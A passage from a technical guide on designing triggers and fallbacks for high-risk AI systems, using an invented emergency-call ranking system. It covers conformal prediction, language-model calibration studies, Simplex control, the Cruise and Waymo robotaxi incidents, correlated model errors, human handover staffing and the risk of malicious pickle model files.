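| 0.995 | 4,000 | 12 | 0.3% | 6,600 |

The threshold from the cost rule has the lowest cost of the four options. The strictest threshold prevents 23 more errors but requires 3,000 more hand-overs. AESIA suggests plotting accuracy against the share of rejected cases, which lets a provider compare many thresholds at once.

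An error rate can mislead if it is reported without coverage, the share of calls the system ranks. Under the first requirement for the invented system, an unranked call does not count as missed, so a system could pass by leaving every difficult call unranked, without helping with the difficult ones. The provider should therefore also limit the share of unranked calls in each language, because a weak language adapter could otherwise leave most callers in that language without a ranking.

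### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a rate the provider chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside *n* cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
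2. Give each case a score that is high when the model is badly wrong, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Choose an error allowance α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With *n* = 999 calibration cases and an error allowance α of 10%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score, since 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the cut-off. In general, the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), which is 90.1% here.

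Suppose the 900th score is 0.7 and the only classes are "urgent" and "not urgent". The set then includes every class that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the set contains one class and the system can rank the call. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both classes and the system hands the call over. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets, so the system hands over many calls.

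The guarantee is an average over all cases, including those the system hands over. If 500 of 1,000 calls have both classes in their set, those sets always include the right answer. If 100 of the other 500 sets are wrong, the overall rate is still 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee, but the system is wrong on 20% of the calls it ranks itself. The average can also hide errors on rare classes. If 5% of calls are urgent, the sets could omit "urgent" for all of those calls and still be right 95% of the time.

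Angelopoulos and Bates describe variants that calibrate each class or group separately. If a 1% allowance applied to urgent calls alone, the provider would need at least 99 urgent calls for calibration. With 999 such calls, the cut-off would be the 990th smallest score.

All of this assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. More precisely, the new and calibration cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the simplest proof assumes that the training data are independent of both the calibration data and the new case.

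*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows how far coverage can fall when the assumption fails. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later data. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task, but by more than 70 on three others. It tended to fall most on tasks where the model relied heavily on a single feature, though this warning sign worked much less well for other types of model.

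The guarantee can also fail when the data stay the same but the software changes. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the precision of the stored numbers in eight small language models and the temperature, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. On one benchmark with a 90% target, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the lowest result was 50.8%. The lower average includes large differences in temperature, so a small change may do less damage. In some other combinations of model and benchmark, a mismatch did little harm or made the sets too cautious.

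A new language adapter changes the invented system's model more directly than a temperature setting does, so the provider should calibrate each adapter version before release. Doula and Mühlhäuser also describe a cautious method that calculates a cut-off for every configuration and uses the highest. This protects against an unexpected switch between known configurations, but it causes more hand-overs and does not protect against an adapter that nobody calibrated.

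### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to withhold an answer. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart. For example, if a caller with a heart attack and a caller with a strained muscle describe their chest pain in the same words, more training data will not help. Novelty rejection applies when an input is very different from the training data, perhaps because of a broken sensor or a distribution shift.

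A confidence threshold is better suited to ambiguous inputs than to unfamiliar ones, because a model can be confidently wrong about an input unlike anything in its training data. If a Ukrainian speaker reaches a recogniser with a Polish adapter, the recogniser may produce a fluent Polish sentence with high confidence. A separate language check on the audio could stop the call before the recogniser produces a transcript. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model but cannot learn from the model's mistakes, because it has no access to the output. The hypothetical system needs both a confidence threshold and a language check.

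The provider can also compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data and raise an alarm if they differ. Such an alarm is hard to interpret. The standard detectors in Lee's study found a shift in all eight supply-chain tasks, including the one that lost only 0.1 percentage points, and the size of the detected shift was almost unrelated to the loss in performance. Unless the provider already knows that the shift is dangerous, a better response is to have people label some recent cases and measure the error rate.

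### How well language models' confidence predicts their errors

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models would decline to answer questions that had no definite answer. For example, a dog owner might give a drug dose per kilogram and ask how much the dog needs, without mentioning its weight. Its 20 datasets contained more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones.

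Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, and some models gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. On one medical dataset, the models almost never declined when they should have. The study tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and o1, and its automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so it is better evidence that this type of failure occurs than of how often it occurs now.

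Later work suggests that training can reduce the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to express it in their answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning makes models better at declining underspecified tasks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to give a fixed "I don't know" answer. This answer is a convenient trigger for a fallback because ordinary software can detect the exact phrase without a second model.

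Recent models also invent fewer facts. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports this rate, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, for a Google model that was then unreleased. The rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A low rate leaves fewer errors for a trigger to catch, but does not show which outputs are wrong.

To test stated confidence, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. Some models with reasonable accuracy had poor Brier scores, which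 is evidence that a provider must measure calibration separately. The researchers stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weaker evidence because the top two models' scores were equal to three decimal places.

Other studies found a general bias towards overconfidence. In the preregistered tests of *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from the user, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

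Agents are harder to calibrate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu point out in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) that errors compound over many steps and that outside tools add further uncertainty. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

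| Model | Actual success | Average predicted success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |

Platt scaling cut the GPT reviewer's calibration error to 0.01, but its confidence would still not be much use as a trigger for a fallback, because an AUROC of 0.58 is barely better than chance. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs worked somewhat better, reducing the share of failed solutions that received a confidence of at least 70% from 72% to 45%.

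The same study shows that triggers based on disagreement can miss errors that models share. If two models each make errors on 2% of cases and the errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04%. But when Kaddour and colleagues asked all three models to predict success before the work began, the models agreed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. The models came from different companies, but their errors were not independent. A provider should measure how often its models make the same error before it treats agreement as evidence.

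Training an agent to predict its own failures can help determine when to stop relying on its output. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a task. In a text-based household simulation, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able to tell a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. Such predictions are therefore more useful for giving difficult tasks to people at the start than for stopping an attempt that is going wrong.

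In separate tests on recorded runs, Hathidara found that in two of three environments, step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence. Anyone buying or building a sophisticated monitor should compare it with a simple one based on measures like these.

### False alarms, missed alarms and hysteresis

A false alarm starts the fallback when the system is working properly, and a missed alarm lets a failure continue. Changing a trigger's threshold to reduce one usually increases the other. With the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, missed alarms would be the greater problem. Across all their methods, 62% of the predicted chances of success for failing attempts were at least 0.7, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

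When errors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the trigger is good. Suppose the invented system ranks 100 of 10,000 calls wrongly, and a trigger catches 90 of these but also fires on 5% of the 9,900 correct ones. Of its 585 alarms, 495 are false. If one error is as bad as 50 hand-overs, the trigger is still worth having, because its 585 hand-overs prevent errors as bad as 4,500 hand-overs. However, dispatchers may stop taking the alarms seriously if about five in six are false.

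Adding triggers interrupts more correct cases. Six independent triggers that each fire on 1% of correct cases would together interrupt almost 6% of them. The provider should remove any trigger that catches almost no errors that the others miss.

A trigger for the whole system can also switch it back and forth between normal operation and the fallback. If the limit is 5% late answers and the true share stays close to 5%, chance alone will repeatedly push the measurement above and below the limit. The dispatchers' queue would keep changing its order, which could be more confusing than either mode. Hysteresis prevents this by using a stricter limit for the return to normal than for the switch to the fallback, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. A minimum time in the fallback adds further stability. Both measures sometimes keep the system in the fallback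 after the problem has gone.

### Two triggers for the invented system

The first trigger applies to single calls. The system leaves a call unranked if its calibrated probability of being urgent is between 2% and 50%, the range from the cost rule, or if the language check finds a language that does not match the loaded adapter. The language check must finish within five seconds to meet the second requirement.

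The 2% limit may still be too high to meet the first requirement, that the system miss at most 1% of urgent calls. Suppose 500 of 10,000 calls are urgent and the system ranks 7,000 calls low. At most five of those 7,000 can be urgent, or about 0.07%. If the low-ranked calls had an average 0.5% chance of being urgent, each could still fall within the 2% limit, but the system would miss about 35 urgent calls, or 7%. The provider would then have to lower the limit and accept more unranked calls. The conflict would also suggest that the provider had given missed urgent calls too little weight when setting the limit.

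The second trigger applies to the whole system. It starts the fallback when three calls in a row, or more than five of the last 100, have no result ten seconds after the caller's first full sentence. A deliberate "unranked" mark counts as a result. The first condition detects a sudden breakdown, but it is far too slow to detect a moderate slowdown. If 10% of calls were late at random, it would be met after about 1,100 calls on average, while the second condition would usually be met within the first 100. If only 1% of calls were late at random, as the third requirement allows, the second condition would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of causing a false alarm in a given set of 100 calls.

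The system returns to normal only after at least 15 minutes, and only if no more than one of the last 100 calls was ranked late. To measure this, it has to keep ranking calls without showing the results to dispatchers. A separate program on another server should do the timing, because a ranking service that has crashed cannot report that it is late.

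## Designing what takes over when the system fails

Once a trigger detects a problem, the fallback has to stop the system, keep a reduced service going or pass the work to people. A fallback that suits one kind of failure can do harm in another, and the fallback itself can fail.

### Whether stopping does harm

A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state, while a fail-operational system keeps a reduced service going because stopping would itself do harm. AESIA's employee promotion system can be fail-safe, since making managers wait a week for a ranking would do little harm. But police stations have to accept crime reports at any time, so AESIA has the provider of the false-report system run it in several data centres and add capacity automatically as demand rises.

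Running the same model in several data centres protects the service against a fire or power failure in one of them, but not against the model's own mistakes, which every copy would repeat. The police may not need this much protection, because officers could still accept every report and treat it as genuine if the system stopped.

Whether it is safe for a system to stop can depend on how long it stays down. An insulin pump that pauses for a few minutes does little harm to most patients, but one that stops for a day can be fatal. A requirement should therefore state the longest acceptable interruption.

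Parts of the same product can also need different treatment. In the invented emergency-call system, the ranking can stop because dispatchers can take calls in order of arrival. The phone line and the queue of waiting calls have to keep working, so the provider should keep them independent of the AI. Stopping the ranking is harmless only if the emergency centre still has enough dispatchers to work without it, and a centre that cut staff after buying the system may not.

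### What can take over

| Fallback | Example in the invented system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | The ranking disappears and dispatchers take calls in order of arrival | Does harm if people have come to depend on the service |
| Last valid output | The screen keeps the last ranking and shows its time | Goes out of date |
| Simpler rules | Any call containing a word such as "unconscious" goes to the top class | Misses whatever the rules leave out |
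| Redundant system | A second model ranks the calls | May make the same mistakes |
| Human takeover | Operators listen to the calls and rank them by hand | There may be too few operators |
| Reversal | The centre recalls an ambulance from the wrong address | Cannot recover lost time |

When the system fails, it can keep showing its last valid output if the information changes slowly. A caller's address from a minute ago is probably still right, but a ranking of calls from ten minutes ago omits new ones, and a patient may have stopped breathing since. The provider should set a time after which the old output disappears from the screen.

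The 2019 expert group gave switching from a statistical method to fixed rules as one example of a fallback. Fixed rules are easy to test and explain. If they can only move calls up the queue, and only a few calls move up, a caller whose keyword is missed is no worse off than if calls were answered in order of arrival. But a word list still needs a correct transcript, so it won't help if a bad language adapter caused the failure. In that case, the dispatcher could ask every caller whether the patient is awake and breathing.

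The ability to undo actions matters most for AI agents, because they act as well as give answers. An agent can restore a deleted booking, but it cannot undo a message that someone has already read. Before release, the provider should identify which actions the agent cannot undo and require a person's approval for them. Restoring an earlier version of a component does not reverse decisions the faulty version already influenced.

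A provider can combine several fallbacks. If the main ranking model fails, a second model could take over, then the word list, and finally order of arrival. The final fallback should not depend on anything that could have failed along with the earlier ones.

### The Simplex design

Engineers who build aircraft, vehicles and robots often want to use a complex controller that they cannot fully verify. The Simplex design pairs it with a simple, verifiable controller and a monitor that switches control between the two.

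*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within the limits from that state onward. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The state is admissible because the car has not hit the wall, but it is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

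The design works as follows:

1. The engineers set the safety limits, build the simple controller and work out from which states it can recover.
2. In normal operation, the complex controller proposes an action in each control cycle, which usually lasts a fraction of a second.
3. The monitor calculates what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more cycle and the simple controller then took over.
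4. If the system could enter an inadmissible state, either before or after that switch, the simple controller takes over immediately.
5. When the system is safe again, the monitor returns control to the complex controller, using hysteresis to avoid constant switching.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must start braking when an obstacle is less than 42 metres away. If it waited until the obstacle was 10 metres away, the car would crash even if the simple controller worked perfectly.

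The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system designed on the same general principle detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the backup again when they change the complex main controller. This would help the invented system because the evidence for its fallback could remain valid as new adapters are added, provided that the fallback uses no adapter. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a backup.

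*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run correctly in every cycle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates them from the neural network with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts. If the network's output arrives late, the monitor can switch to the simple controller. In tests with a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned component. However, the network and the fallback ran on the same chip, so a hardware fault could have disabled both.

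Engineers also need to know which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as a constraint on any safe switching rule. If engineers underestimate the range of recoverable states, the monitor interrupts the complex controller too often, and if they overestimate it, the monitor acts too late. For the rover, Nesti and colleagues set limits on speed and distance from obstacles. Emergency calls have no equations of motion, but a provider can still set limits on measurable quantities, which could include the number of callers waiting.

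### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise crash

In automated driving, the safe stop is called the minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, a document published by the engineering organisation SAE. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means a "stable stopped" condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. The definition therefore leaves open whether a stop in a busy traffic lane is good enough.

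The United Nations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The drafters had begun to use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition", which does not specify where a vehicle may stop. SAE's April proposal, *ADS* (2026), notes that the draft did not require manufacturers to report when a vehicle had reached this condition in an unsafe place.

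In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her, then injured her further while trying to reach its minimal risk condition.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or pulling it over out of traffic. The choice depended on factors such as where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over with the pedestrian still underneath.

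Koopman reconstructed the timing from investigation reports commissioned by Cruise. The car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, so remote staff could not assess the situation before it moved again. It then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres). Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. It stopped early because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, which activated another safety mode. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

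Cruise recalled the software, which ran on 950 units, and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary. Investigators had found no hardware or software failure. The fallback ran as designed, but it relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. Fault injection that only disconnected parts would probably not have revealed this weakness. To find it, a tester would have had to give the fallback a false description of the collision.

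*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved again. More generally, a system that cannot interpret its situation should use the fallback that depends least on interpreting it. The invented system should therefore not use a transcript from a suspect adapter to choose a call's fallback.

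### Two models that make the same mistake

A redundant system protects against a failure only if the spare part does not fail at the same time. Two models that each miss 2% of urgent calls would miss the same call only 0.04% of the time if their errors were independent.

Now suppose that 10% of each model's failures have a shared cause, such as static that destroys the decisive words for both. These shared failures affect 0.2% of urgent calls. Each model also misses another 1.8% of urgent calls for unrelated reasons, and these misses coincide by chance on 0.018 × 0.018 = 0.03% of calls. Both models therefore miss about 0.23% of urgent calls, almost six times as many as if all their failures were independent. Even if the provider eliminated every chance coincidence, both models would still miss 0.2%.

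Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula. If the models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one study, 15 language models judged whether statements were true, and the errors in their written answers had an average correlation of 0.25. The models made errors far more than 2% of the time, so using 0.25 for the emergency calls is only an illustration.

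| Relationship between the models' errors | Share of urgent calls both miss | Calls missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.04% | 4 |
| 10% of failures have a shared cause | 0.23% | 23 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 0.53% | 53 |
| Identical errors | 2% | 200 |

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

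Later studies of other tasks found similar problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model reached 90.5%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by 12 models. Majority voting produced less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and no combination did better than the best single model.

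Choosing models carefully can make a fallback model less likely to repeat the main model's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models selected for differences in how they produce text were less likely to agree on a wrong answer. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models' results on calculation problems had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65, so their failures overlapped only partly.

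Buying the second model from another company is not enough. Gorbett and colleagues also used classifiers based on the models' internal signals. With one type, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy also matters, so a second model whose errors are less correlated with the first's may bring no benefit if it is less accurate.

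These studies did not test emergency calls, but the invented system has an obvious shared cause of failure, because two ranking models that read the same transcript receive the same errors. A second speech recogniser of a different design may therefore be more useful than a second ranking model. The provider should measure how often the two complete chains both miss an urgent call. Showing a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence would take 2,995 urgent calls without a joint miss.

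Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester gives both models a statement and its opposite in separate questions. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The invented provider could ask whether call A is more urgent than call B, then whether B is more urgent than A. The test misses mistakes that the models make consistently, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

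Error rates also depend on how the provider combines the models' outputs. If a call goes to the top class whenever either model considers it urgent, the system misses fewer urgent calls but raises more false alarms. Two models that each put 10% of non-urgent calls in the top class would together put up to 20% there, or 19% if their errors were independent. Either figure would exceed the 15% limit in the first requirement. Having people decide the calls on which the models disagree avoids this, but only if enough people are available.

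### Handing over to people

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output.

The provider still has to decide what a safe state is. In the invented system, the stop button should remove the ranking but keep every call in the queue. Leaving the old ranking on the screen would be dangerous because dispatchers might not notice it had stopped updating.

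Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how many people are needed, so the provider and deployer have to calculate the number for the worst hour they expect.

Suppose an emergency centre receives 300 calls an hour during a storm, and its AI system leaves 40% of them unranked. These 120 calls an hour go to four operators, who listen and rank them by hand. Each can handle 12 an hour, so together they handle 48, and the queue grows by 72 an hour. If the operators take calls in order of arrival, someone who calls after one hour waits about 90 minutes.

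Ten operators could handle 120 calls an hour only if the calls arrived at perfectly regular intervals. A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, allows for random arrivals and varying call lengths. With twelve operators, about 45% of callers would have to wait, and the average wait across all callers would be just over a minute. With fourteen, those figures would fall to 17% and about 13 seconds.

Few centres can keep ten extra operators ready for a storm. With four extra operators, the system can hand over at most 16% of the 300 calls before the queue grows steadily, and somewhat less to keep waits short. Above that level, the centre needs a fallback that requires no extra operators. The simplest is to remove the ranking and have dispatchers take all calls in order of arrival.

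The centre has to switch to its fallback while it can still recover, as in the Simplex design. Suppose dispatchers can safely absorb a backlog of 20 calls, and the switch takes five minutes. If the backlog is growing by 72 calls an hour, it will grow by six during the switch, so the centre must start switching by the time 14 calls are waiting.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, too many requests for human help disrupted Waymo's robotaxi service in San Francisco. A power cut had left nearly a third of the city without electricity, and many traffic lights were dark. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

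Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed.

According to Waymo's later filing to California's transport regulator (2026), the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

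At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark traffic lights, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a March 2026 public hearing, but that number appears to count stops, because only 829 vehicles were operating.

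Even so, people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three vehicles hindered the emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters at two fires. Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold.

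The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered other possible causes, including lost wireless communications and poor management of requests for remote assistance. Waymo's accounts suggest that remote assistance was overloaded, but they do not show whether the company had too few workers or handled requests in a bad order. The order could matter a great deal because some robotaxis were blocking others. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to vehicles.

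Waiting for a person would have prevented further harm in the Cruise crash, but it caused harm in San Francisco because one event made many cars request help within a short time. A provider therefore has to consider what happens when a single unit uses the fallback and when every unit uses it at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the load on remote workers but removes some human checks, so the company needs evidence that the cars can manage without them.

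In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The incident shows that a company needs to rehearse for other kinds of emergency besides the last one it had. Because the cause was different, it does not show that the changes for power cuts had failed.

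### Rehearsing the fallback

The 2019 assessment list, as reproduced in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, includes a question about whether developers have defined and tested their fallback plans. A useful rehearsal of those plans has to produce more than a yes-or-no answer.

The provider can automatically test the technical switch to the fallback by crashing the ranking service at random moments on an isolated copy of the invented system and checking whether the fallback starts in time. If all 299 of 299 independent attempts succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%, but this bound applies only to the kinds of crash tested.

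Staff cannot repeat a drill hundreds of times, so drills are better suited to finding problems, such as a missing password or an instruction that two operators understand differently. The first drill can use a training room, with recorded calls arriving at five times the normal rate and operators who do not know when the ranking will disappear. Later, the centre could switch off the ranking in live operation on a quiet morning, with extra staff present and a supervisor who can restore it immediately.

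In each drill, the centre and the provider should record:

- how long it takes from the fault to the start of the fallback;
- whether any calls disappear or appear twice;
- the longest wait of an urgent caller;
- how many calls each operator ranks per hour, and how many of those rankings are wrong;
- whether the system returns to normal without putting finished calls back in the queue.

Some drills should disable several services at once. A power cut might take out the ranking, the operators' phones and the provider's support line, and the backup for each may work only if the others are available. Drills should also include the outside organisations that would be involved in a real failure. At the hearing in San Francisco, officials asked Waymo and the city's agencies to develop joint plans for major emergencies.

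Backups of models and data also need testing. AESIA suggests counting incorrect data restores. If an emergency centre runs the system on its own computers, it has to test restores on them, because a successful restore in the provider's data centre is little evidence that one will work on the emergency centre's equipment.

A fallback can decay without any fault appearing in normal operation. One sign is a growing workload with the same number of staff. Waymo's confirmation requests dated from when its operation was much smaller. Another sign is that switching or restoring takes longer than in the previous drill. The centre should also check how many operators have ranked calls by hand in the past few months, and whether the fallback rules still match current medical advice. If the provider has added a language to the main system but not to the second model, callers in that language no longer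 have the same backup.

The results of a drill should change the limits on the system's use. If a drill shows that the four operators can handle 30 calls an hour together instead of 48, the system can hand over at most 10% of 300 calls, not 16%. Until the centre has more operators, the centre will have to switch to order of arrival sooner.

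## Loading model files and software packages at run time

Tests and drills provide evidence about the system as it was when they were run. If the system later loads a new model file or software package, that evidence may no longer apply. The new component may also contain malicious code, and opening the model file or installing the package can be enough to run that code.

### Dynamic loading and fixed builds

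Dynamic loading means a system fetches or activates a component while running. In a fixed build, the provider selects every file before release, checks and tests the complete set, and ships exactly those files, so every customer runs what the provider tested until the next release. A fixed build can still contain a malicious file if the provider's checks miss it.

Some systems combine the two. The invented emergency-call system could ship with all its language adapters and activate the right one for each call, which would let the provider test every adapter beforehand. If the system instead downloaded the newest adapter from an online store, its first use might be in a real emergency.

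Malicious code can get in by several routes:

| Route | What can run | With whose permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model file in the pickle format | Any function named in the file | Those of the program that opens the file |
| Code in a model repository | Program files supplied with the model | Those of the program that loads the model |
| Configuration file | Another model or script that the file points to | Those of the program that loads the model |
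| Package installed by an agent | The package's installation code, and later the package itself | Those of the agent |
| Automatic update | A new version of a package already in use | Those of the program that installs or uses it |

An attacker who hides code in an adapter gains the permissions of the service that loads it. If the invented system's transcription service can read live calls and change the dispatchers' queue, the code could copy the calls or remove callers from the queue.

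*Dynamic / On-the-Fly Dependency Injection*, an entry in Pillar Security's catalogue of AI risks, links the loading of packages during execution to Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers attacks, and to Article 25, which requires help from suppliers. That help may often be missing, because many of the files and packages that AI systems load fall under Article 25's exemption for open-source components.

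### How a pickle file runs code

A trained model consists mainly of its parameters, also called weights. To share a model, developers save its weights and the information needed to rebuild it in a file. Many use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects.

A pickle file contains a list of instructions. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how Python reads one:

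1. Python starts a small interpreter, which carries out the instructions in order.
2. Some instructions create simple values, such as numbers and lists.
3. Others import a function by name and call it with values from the file.
4. At the end, the interpreter passes the finished object to the program that opened the file.

The third step has legitimate uses, such as calling a function that arranges the weights in the right shape. An attacker can instead name a function that runs commands on the computer. Those commands run before the program has received a model, so testing the model's behaviour afterwards cannot prevent them. The file can also contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

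Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models, have collected information about victims' computers, stolen login details and opened connections that let attackers control the machines.

Security specialists have warned about pickle since at least 2011, but it remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only in that format.

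### What safetensors does and does not prevent

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file stores the weights and has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader doesn't need to check which functions are safe. According to Kellas and colleagues, independent security audits support the format's reputation for safety.

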